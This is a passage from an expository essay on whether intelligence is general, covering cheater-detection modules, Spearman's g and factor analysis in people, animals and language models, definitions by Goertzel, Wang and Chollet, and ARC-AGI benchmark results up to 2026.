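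Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to a mechanism for detecting cheaters, people who take a benefit without meeting the condition for it. They report that children can detect cheaters by age three or four, and that people in the Amazon who live by hunting and gardening do so as reliably as adults in advanced market economies. These findings make it unlikely that people learn the skill at school or from commerce. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that general-purpose reasoning does not plausibly explain how people think about exchange.

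Other results fit this account less well. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) note that people also tend to do well when a rule concerns physical danger, such as "If you handle acid, you must wear gloves." Somebody who forgets the gloves isn't cheating anyone, so people must have either another module for hazards or an ability that covers both cases.

*A cheater-detection module?* points to a difference between the rules themselves. The letter rule describes how things are, whereas the beer rule states what people must do. People usually fail with the first sort of rule and succeed with the second. One possible reason is that a single bad card makes the letter rule false, but a drinking law remains in force when a sixteen-year-old breaks it. The only task is then to look for offenders, which leads people to the right cards. If this is correct, the experiments reveal a skill with obligations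 in general, which is much broader than a skill with exchange.

*Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?* concludes that the hypothesis "has in fact not yet been tested", because researchers had relied almost exclusively on this one puzzle. Cosmides and Tooby disagree. They say they have tested each well-specified alternative in turn and that none explains the pattern of results.

Subject matter also affects how well language models reason. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) tested them on Wason's puzzle, among others. Language models did not evolve a module for detecting cheaters, so a learner can come to reason better about some subjects than others without one. But the models learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up a habit that is innate in people.

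The pass rates show that people don't apply logic evenly to every subject. They are weaker evidence against a general ability to reason, because some people solve the abstract version. Anyone can check the answer by taking the cards one at a time and asking whether anything on the back could break the rule. This method works for letters, drinks or acid. But it doesn't come naturally, and simple explanations may not be enough. Wason warned some participants against the usual mistake and gave them examples, but very few then got the puzzle completely right.

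### Why a general ability might evolve

There is also a theoretical case for modules. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2021) argues for dropping the word but explains why the idea was attractive. Natural selection favours solutions to specific problems, such as finding food or surviving shifting alliances, and a mechanism that contains no information about these problems can't solve them adequately. The no-free-lunch theorem similarly implies that a learner needs assumptions. Goldfeder and colleagues add that an organism that can live in several environments has traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one.

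The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald argued in 2005 that natural selection would also favour general mechanisms. Some problems don't recur in the same form often enough for a module to evolve. For example, a group that moves to a new valley may find unfamiliar plants, different prey and neighbours with their own tactics. Chiappe and MacDonald proposed that evolved motives such as hunger and fear set the goals, while working memory and a general ability to learn about causes let people find new ways of reaching them. This partly answers the objection that a general mechanism would have nothing to set its goals.

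Their view allows the mind to have some modules. People could have specialised equipment for seeing, for moving and perhaps for catching cheaters, together with slower abilities that work on almost any subject. A person could then need a lot of practice to learn calculus but no lessons to recognise a face. Calculus is harder for massive modularity to explain, since no module can have evolved for it. Its defenders have to say that people learn calculus by combining modules that evolved for other purposes. But if modules can combine so freely, the mind as a whole is fairly general, even if its parts are specialised.

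### Paper, mathematics and instruments

Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. On paper, it takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition, which a patient twelve-year-old can manage. The paper stores the intermediate results, and the method breaks the problem into steps small enough to do mentally. Instruments such as the telescopes and microphones that Uexküll listed similarly extend the senses.

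The extra range that tools provide may not belong to the person. Barack and Jaegle attribute it to the person and the tools together. If every tool counted as part of a person's own ability, anyone who could copy a chess program's moves from a laptop would be far better at chess than Carlsen without one, even though the program chooses the moves. Someone who multiplies on paper does every step personally, so it is more natural to give that person the credit.

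A fairer test is to give different agents the same tools, much as the Hayeses gave Viki a human home. A chimpanzee can't do long multiplication with a pencil, and Deep Blue can't use a library, but a child can learn to do both. This test measures how well an agent can use what others have invented, which is all most people need to do. Inventing long multiplication was much harder than learning it, and can fairly be credited to a few people and the traditions they worked in.

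Tools can't help with functions that have no pattern, and nobody builds an instrument without suspecting that there is something to detect. Echolocation itself was once a blind spot of this kind. In the 1790s the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still avoid obstacles, and experiments with blocked ears suggested that they somehow used their hearing. Nobody could explain how, because the bats seemed to be silent. In 1938 Donald Griffin and George Pierce picked up the bats' calls with a detector for sounds too high for people to hear. Finding the explanation took well over a century, even though people could watch the bats fly. People may never think to look for a blind spot that has no visible effects.

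## Do abilities rise and fall together in people, animals and AI models?

In people, skill at one kind of mental task is a fairly good guide to skill at another, which might not be true if the mind were only a collection of separate modules. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to be better than average at arithmetic and puzzles. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, affected performance on all the tests. Psychologists have since found the same positive correlations in many populations, and other researchers have looked for them in animals and AI models.

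### How psychologists calculate g

A correlation of 1 between two tests means that they rank people in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that one score is no help in predicting the other. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The figures in this table are invented, but their average is typical:

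| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Puzzles | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1 |

*Factor analysis* is an attempt to account for such a table with fewer numbers. A test's *loading* is its correlation with a factor. If a single factor explains all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory reproduce this table exactly. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and memory is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

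An analyst can find vocabulary's loading by multiplying its correlations with two other tests, dividing by the correlation between those two, and taking the square root. Arithmetic and puzzles give 0.56 × 0.56 / 0.49 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. Arithmetic and memory give 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, which is also 0.64. With real data, different pairs of tests never give exactly the same result. If the results differ widely, the analyst adds more factors, such as one for verbal tests.

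Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores that the factor accounts for. The four squares here average 0.495, so g accounts for about half of the variance. Ilić and Gignac give 40% to 50% as the usual range for people. A related technique, *principal component analysis*, also includes some of the variance peculiar to each test and would give about 62% for the same table. Percentages from studies that used different techniques are therefore only roughly comparable.

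The result doesn't depend much on which standard set of tests a psychologist uses. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which g factors from different sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. People's g scores also help predict their education, job performance and health.

### Three explanations of the pattern

Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from a single mental capacity that might cause it. Spearman believed in such a capacity and called it "mental energy". Arthur Jensen, a later defender of g, thought the capacity might be the brain's speed or efficiency, and some neuroscientists have linked it to a network of frontal and parietal brain regions.

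In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between test scores could arise without any general capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests will have about 25 processes in common, or half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis would find a strong g, although no process is involved in every test. Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a modern version in 2016. In their theory, different tests need some of the same processes, such as controlling attention, as well as specialised ones, so someone who is weak in a shared process will do worse on many tests.

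Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well can learn more mathematics from books, and mathematics may help with reading technical material. Suppose that children's potentials for the two subjects are unrelated, but each ability ends up at its own potential plus a quarter of the other's level. The two abilities will then correlate at 0.47.

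All three explanations can produce the same table of correlations, so factor analysis can't show which is right. Researchers need other evidence, such as studies that follow children as they grow or that train one ability and test the rest. Krakauer cites the view of Savi and colleagues that g is an index that summarises a system without causing anything in it. Similarly, a share index rises when most share prices rise, but it doesn't push any of them up.

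### Differences between minds and the workings of one mind

A firm could sell household robots that each contain three unrelated programs, for cooking, chess and translation, with better versions of all three in the more expensive robots. Tests of a thousand of these robots would reveal a strong general factor, even though each robot is three narrow optimisers in one casing. A thousand identical robots that could learn anything a person can would show no general factor, because they wouldn't differ from one another.

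A factor found by comparing people therefore can't show whether any one person's mind works by a general ability. It also leaves out abilities that people have in common, such as the ability to learn a language, because an ability contributes to g only to the extent that people differ in it.

The same tests can also yield a stronger or weaker g in different groups of people. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported in 1989 that mental tests correlate most strongly among people with low IQs. Standard sets of tests agree closely, but psychologists chose all of them to test the human mind, so none measures echolocation, for example.

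### Evidence from animals

Few researchers can give a long series of tests to hundreds of apes, so some compare species instead. *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) compares 62 primate species using published reports of animals inventing new behaviour, learning from each other, using tools and extracting hidden food. It corrects for how much research each species had received. Species with many reports of one of these behaviours tended to have many reports of the others too.

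A few species that lead on every measure can create a strong correlation between the measures even if the remaining species show little pattern. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* describes an earlier count by Reader and Laland, in which three groups supplied 96% of the recorded tool use: chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys. Their rates were still two to five standard deviations above the primate average after a correction for research effort. The factor also describes how species differ, and individuals of the same species may differ in other ways.

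Tests within a species avoid this problem. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks that made different demands on their senses, movements and motives. Performance on all the tasks correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variance. Mice that explored more also learned better, so the factor may partly reflect temperament. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave a broad set of tasks to cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, and also found evidence of a general factor. Ilić and Gignac mention similar findings in orangutans, dogs and deer. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis noted in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (2014) that most studies that had looked for a general factor within or among primate species had found one.

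Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed this research and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. But they warned that researchers still had to validate inferring general intelligence from a statistical factor, particularly in primates, and proposed ways to test this inference. They also favoured the view that young animals build up much of their intelligence through social contact.

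Other results support critics who think that primate abilities evolved separately. In 2012 Federica Amici and colleagues reanalysed the scores of individual apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks. Task and species each accounted for 17% of the variance, and differences between individuals mattered very little. *The lemur baseline* compared three lemur species with four species of apes and monkeys. Apes and baboons did better on the spatial tests, but the lemurs matched the apes and monkeys on the social tests, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. The researchers concluded that the abilities are fairly specific to each domain. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues also found no support for the hypothesis that species differ in general intelligence, because the toddlers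 they tested outperformed chimpanzees only on the social tests.

These comparisons are good evidence against ranking species on a single scale, but they don't rule out a general factor within each species. Cheetahs run faster than seals but swim more slowly, yet the fittest cheetah may well beat other cheetahs at both. Amici and colleagues' study is more direct evidence about individuals, but it conflicts with the tamarin result, and such studies usually include too few animals to settle the question.

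### Evidence from AI models

AI models are much easier to test in large numbers. In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near copies, so the main analysis used only 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are well above those for people.

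The choice of tests explains part of the difference. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and none measured spatial ability. Several tests also had hundreds of questions, which reduces the effect of luck. Among the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation was 0.63.

The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short tests that drew their questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, while a test of health knowledge correlated at 0.94 with a test on European history. Models averaged only 33% on one of the two mathematics tests, when guessing would have earned 25%, so luck had a large influence on those scores. Two tests of the same ability can therefore have a low correlation because one of them measures it badly.

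Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities below the general factor, similar to those psychologists find in people. The data supported only one, which combined reading with knowledge. They call the general factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or merely how much a model has learned.

Later studies used newer models and different *benchmarks*, the standard tests for AI. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another collection, along with two much weaker factors. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six kinds of creative task, and even there one factor accounted for 81.5%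 of the variance.

Haznitrama and colleagues suspect that many benchmarks measure the same thing, so they gave AI models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use to examine particular mental functions. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. In people, matrix puzzles are among the best measures of abstract reasoning, which is closely tied to g. But the models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average scores on general benchmarks. The experiment covered only ten models, so the figure is rough. If it holds up, the general factor in AI models differs from the one in people, even though researchers find both with the same mathematics.

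Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and described the results with eight factors, including understanding long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Their method treats the factors as uncorrelated and favours solutions in which each task depends mainly on a few of them. This tends to divide a general factor among several narrower ones, so finding eight factors doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies. The number of factors is partly the analyst's choice, and Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is uniquely correct.

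### Size, shared data and copied models

Larger models usually do better at most things. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training. The gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how much of the pattern is due to model size, using 4,395 models and 19 kinds of reasoning problem. The average correlation between scores on different kinds of problem was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. So models that do well for their size on one kind of problem tend to do well for their size on others.

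Kearns also argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the problems' shared variance. A second analysis, which adjusted for size and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, found two large factors instead, accounting for 41% and 36%. However, using the S-shaped curve without adjusting for size also produced two large factors, with 41% and 37%, so the change of curve seems to have split the general factor, not the adjustment for size.

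Whether size counts as a distortion depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know what else models have in common needs to control for size. But if larger networks are better at almost everything, size is a common cause of the kind Spearman was looking for. It may still not work through a single ability, because a larger network could have room for more separate skills, much as the expensive robots had a better version of every program.

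Krakauer mentions two other reasons why AI scores may rise together. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers try to improve their results on well-known benchmarks. A company with better data and more staff may therefore raise many scores at once.

Models are also less independent of each other than people in a study usually are. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, many of which were modified or merged versions of a few originals. Treating such related models as separate cases makes the results look more certain than they are. They still found a general factor, together with a separate factor for each benchmark, and linked about 40% of the variance to model size and about 9% to who had submitted the model.

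### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer tracked the general factor over time, using 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The last period has too few models for that analysis, so its figure uses only the four benchmarks other than science.

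| Models included | Number of models | Benchmarks | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| All periods together | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| All periods, after removing the upward trend | 19 | 5 | 77% |

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is in how closely the scores move together. The average score rose from 59% in the first of these periods to 80% in the second. Krakauer thinks that companies at first all took the same approach, building bigger networks, and then began to specialise, for example in long chains of reasoning or in programming. Scores move together closely across all periods combined partly because early models do badly on every test and late ones do well.

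Specialisation is plausible, but with only seven models, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.95. Krakauer calls the figure from four models merely descriptive. Correlations can also fall when many models get close to full marks, because the small differences that remain depend more on luck. Krakauer suggests that models now leave routine work to tools such as calculators and code interpreters, but these benchmarks were designed for models without tools, so they can't show this.

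Krakauer also subtracted the general component, which left seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as trade-offs between skills, but most of it follows from the subtraction. Each model's remaining scores have to roughly cancel out, so a model that scores higher than its general component predicts on one benchmark must score lower than predicted on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more interesting, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school mathematics and programming (0.53).

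Some of Krakauer's counts are inconsistent. One passage refers to 28 pairs among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs, and 28 pairs would require eight. Another refers to 15 correlations among five benchmarks, which form only ten pairs. Krakauer also describes 246 filled cells out of 546 as 42%, but the correct figure is 45%. These errors don't change the percentages in the table.

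### From a general factor to intelligence in the abstract

According to Ilić and Gignac, Gignac and Szodorai proposed in 2024 that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the positive correlations among abilities, not to a human level of ability. This would match how psychologists use "general intelligence". But AGI would then be a property of a population, so no single machine could have it, however capable. A large group of weak programs could have it if their abilities were positively correlated.

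An individual's g score is similarly limited, because it only measures how that individual compares with others who took the same tests. Nobody could calculate g scores for Kasparov and Deep Blue from their results alone. Nor could anyone compare a mouse's score with a language model's, since the two factors come from different tests and different populations. Universal intelligence gives each agent a score that doesn't depend on other agents, once someone has chosen a reference machine. The existence of g is no evidence that a natural scale of that kind exists, because g is a regularity within a particular population and set of tests.

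Positive correlations throughout a set of tests are possible only because people choose problems that have something in common. If every possible problem counted equally, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, success on some problems would have to come with failure on others, and the correlations between problems would average slightly below zero, as Krakauer's leftover scores did. Defenders of world-range generality would expect positive correlations if the world's problems share a good deal of structure. But the robots with three separate programs would produce the same correlations, so anyone who wants to know whether a particular agent is general has to test it on tasks that it wasn't built or trained for.

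## Can a definition be relative to a range of tasks and still be useful?

To find out whether an agent can cope with tasks it wasn't built for, someone has to choose the tasks. Several researchers have built this choice into their definitions of intelligence, so anyone who uses one has to state a range of tasks. These researchers give up Legg and Hutter's ambition of a single scale for all agents, but their definitions can still be useful if evidence shows which range matters for a given purpose.

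### Goertzel's weights

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", proposed a definition of this kind in 2010. Like Legg and Hutter, he added up an agent's expected success over many environments, but he didn't weight them by simplicity. Whoever uses his definition has to supply the probability of each environment and the importance of each goal within it:

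intelligence = sum over environments and goals of (probability of the environment × weight of the goal × expected success)

Which delivery driver does better depends on these weights. Alice (20 minutes at home, 90 elsewhere) does far worse than Beth (25 and 30) when all ten towns count equally. But if 95% of deliveries are in the home town, Alice averages 23.5 minutes and Beth 25.25. Alice is ahead whenever the home town's share is above about 92%. The firm can find the true share in its order book, but Legg and Hutter could not use any such record to choose a reference machine.

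Goertzel defined breadth separately, as how evenly an agent's success is spread across contexts. With 95% of deliveries at home, Alice would count as more intelligent and Beth as broader.

A second version of his definition divides success by the computing resources the agent uses. This measures efficiency, which universal intelligence leaves out, but it can favour weak agents. Suppose one program succeeds 90% of the time using 1,000 units of computation, and another succeeds 1% of the time using one unit. The first scores 0.0009 and the second scores 0.01, about eleven times as much.

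### Wang's conditions

Pei Wang, another AI researcher, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. His definition is relative to a set of working conditions rather than a list of tasks. The system has limited memory and processing power, and it has to respond in time and accept questions and information that its designers didn't foresee. A driver with an incomplete map, a noon deadline and an unexpected road closure is in this position.

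On Wang's definition, a program that sorts lists by a fixed method is not intelligent, however fast it runs, because it doesn't adapt. AIXI, which Legg and Hutter put at the top of their scale, is not intelligent either, because it has unlimited computing power.

Wang's conditions fit nearly everything people and animals do, which makes his definition realistic. It is less helpful for comparisons, because it can't be used to rank two systems that adapt to different things.

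### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Two years after his essay against general intelligence, Chollet published a definition that allows for it within limits. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a stated *scope*, or range of tasks. The efficiency depends on three quantities:

- *Priors* are whatever the system already knows about a task when it starts, from evolution, its designers or earlier training. The word is broader here than in probability theory.
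- *Experience* is the relevant information the system receives while learning the task.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of the task the system has to work out for itself because neither its priors nor its practice examples cover it.

Chollet measures all three as shares of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. In simplified form, a system that reaches the required level of skill gets this score for a task:

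score = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Its intelligence is the average of these scores over the scope, with more weight for tasks that matter more.

Suppose three programs play a new card game equally well, and the shortest program that plays at this level is 1,000 bits long. The first two start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge and have to work out 500 bits for themselves. One learns quickly and needs 300 bits of information from practice. The other fails to absorb most of what it sees, and a repeated hint counts again if the program has not yet absorbed it, so its total from practice reaches 2,300 bits. The third program's designers built in the whole solution beforehand.

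| Program | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Preloaded program | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary test of skill would give all three the same mark, but Chollet's formula gives the preloaded program zero because it had nothing to work out. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, explains that developers with unlimited priors or training data can build skill into a system, which hides how well the system itself generalises. Deep Blue's engineers gave it its chess skill this way. The giant look-up table that could nearly match AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure would also score zero on Chollet's.

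The formula also avoids Goertzel's problem with feeble agents, since a system must reach the required skill before its efficiency counts. Priors and experience are both amounts of information, so they can be added together, unlike computing time and electricity. But these amounts are Kolmogorov complexities, which depend on a reference machine and can't be calculated exactly.

Some readers doubt the approach itself. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a blog post, argues that a prior is an awkward summary of what somebody believes and that human minds don't really work with priors. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiency is a sign of intelligence. The second view seems right, because people call an experienced doctor's diagnosis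 intelligent even if she learned slowly and now relies on what she knows.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one easy puzzle, the first grids contain green lines on a black background, and in the second grids, the black squares that a green line completely encloses have turned yellow. Colouring every square near a green line would be wrong, because a line with a gap doesn't enclose any squares.

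Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles shouldn't help. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as a basic sense of shape and the idea that objects persist. This is meant to give people and machines similar priors.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version but needs more steps of reasoning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying things.

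ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the tasks. This means that at least one person solved each task, not that people averaged 100%. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 test and scored 97% and 98%, solving every puzzle between them. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. Ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and the designers considered it for inclusion if at least two finished every level. A typical person might therefore fail many of the tasks.

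AI systems did badly on each version at first and then improved, more quickly each time:

| Version | Date | System | Score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | About 20% | — |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% | — |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | $0.004 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | $0.20 a task |
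| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% | $26,098 in total |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% | $18,817 in total |

The early figures for ARC-AGI-2 come from eWeek, which also reported 0.0% for Claude 3.7. The 2026 competition result comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that four teams passed 85%. The table leaves out OpenAI's o3, which did better than the competition entries on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. According to TBPN Digest (2026), o3 cost roughly $2,000 a task.

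ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency as well as success, by counting moves. The score for a level is the human baseline divided by the system's number of moves, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

GPT-6 Astra met this standard comfortably. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline is the median among only those players who completed the level. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with OpenAI's memory features and 70.3% without them, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard set-up with 81.2%.

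Astra cost much more per game than the human testers. Its 99.9% score on the test's 55 games cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

### Do high scores show efficient learning?

Astra learned efficiently within the games. ARC Prize found that once the best models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could finish the games.

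But Chollet's formula also counts a system's prior knowledge, which the test can't measure. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that models' skill on the first two versions came partly from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning correctly matched ARC's code numbers to colours, such as 3 to green, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC puzzles, but not that anyone had generated millions more.

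ARC-AGI-3's designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones, which rules out simple memorisation. But a developer can still train a model on a large variety of other invented games, and outsiders cannot tell how much of a model's skill comes from that training.

Human testers also have prior experience. They have handled physical objects for decades, and many have played video games. If this experience doesn't disqualify them, a model's training shouldn't automatically disqualify the model. Under the formula, prior knowledge would count against both, but nobody can say how many bits of a person's childhood or a model's training are relevant to a new game. The scores are therefore good evidence of how efficiently a trained model learns a new game, but not of how efficiently it acquired the abilities it already had.

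Some researchers try to limit the earlier learning. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch for an hour and a half on roughly a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC's first version but only 7% in the second. Vakde argues that ARC is still far from solved as a test of learning from little data. A network like this may come closer to what Chollet's definition rewards than a large language model with a much higher score.

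A system can be cheap to run without learning efficiently, though, because cost mostly reflects computation, which isn't in Chollet's formula. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that the cost of systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold. In an extreme case, a program by Case and Danger that uses no neural network solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). But its designers gave it pattern detectors based on core knowledge, which count as priors.

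The software around the model also matters. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. The researchers had supplied much of the skill, and that skill didn't transfer to the second game.

The memory features that raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it gets too long. They contain no advice about the games. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the higher score seems the fairer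 comparison with people. ARC Prize reports both scores and thinks a future AGI should succeed in the standard set-up too.

Competition entries involve more engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It ran an open model on limited hardware without internet access. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, it tested its ideas with short sequences of moves and kept files of rules it had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices about design and training, so the scores reflect the designer's skill as well as the system's.

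The puzzles are also limited in scope. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, pointing out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of ARC in early 2027 that will test the invention of new ideas.

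ARC Prize also chooses tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard, and it replaces them when AI catches up. This is a sensible way to find out what AI still lacks. But tasks chosen this way are not a fair sample of any wider range, so low scores on a new version don't show that AI is less general than people overall.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues share Chollet's emphasis on learning but object to calling the result general. They propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), AI that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast an agent learns new skills.

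Goldfeder and colleagues set three criteria for a good definition. It should be feasible, so that something could in theory meet it. It should be consistent, so that a definition that claims generality is really general. And it should be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They then find one fault in each of seven definitions, two of which they attribute to Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind:

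| Definition, in brief | Attributed to | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a well-educated adult's mental versatility and proficiency | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not consistent |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Morris and colleagues | Not consistent |
| Can do nearly any cognitive task people can | Hassabis | Not consistent |
| Acquires skills efficiently over a scope of tasks | Chollet | Not consistent |
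| Performs a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Morris and colleagues | Not feasible |
| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Legg and Hutter | Not feasible |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Not assessable |

Goldfeder and colleagues list the definition about economically valuable work twice, with a different fault each time. They explain that a definition may have several faults and that they list only one, so the two entries don't contradict each other. But the difference suggests that they chose which fault to list fairly loosely.

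Four of the seven definitions fail only because they use the word "general" for a limited range. Chollet, for instance, admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. But ordinary English allows this use: a general hospital treats most illnesses, and we call it general even though it provides only medical care. If the four definitions said "broad" instead of "general", the objection would disappear and the definitions would be just as useful.

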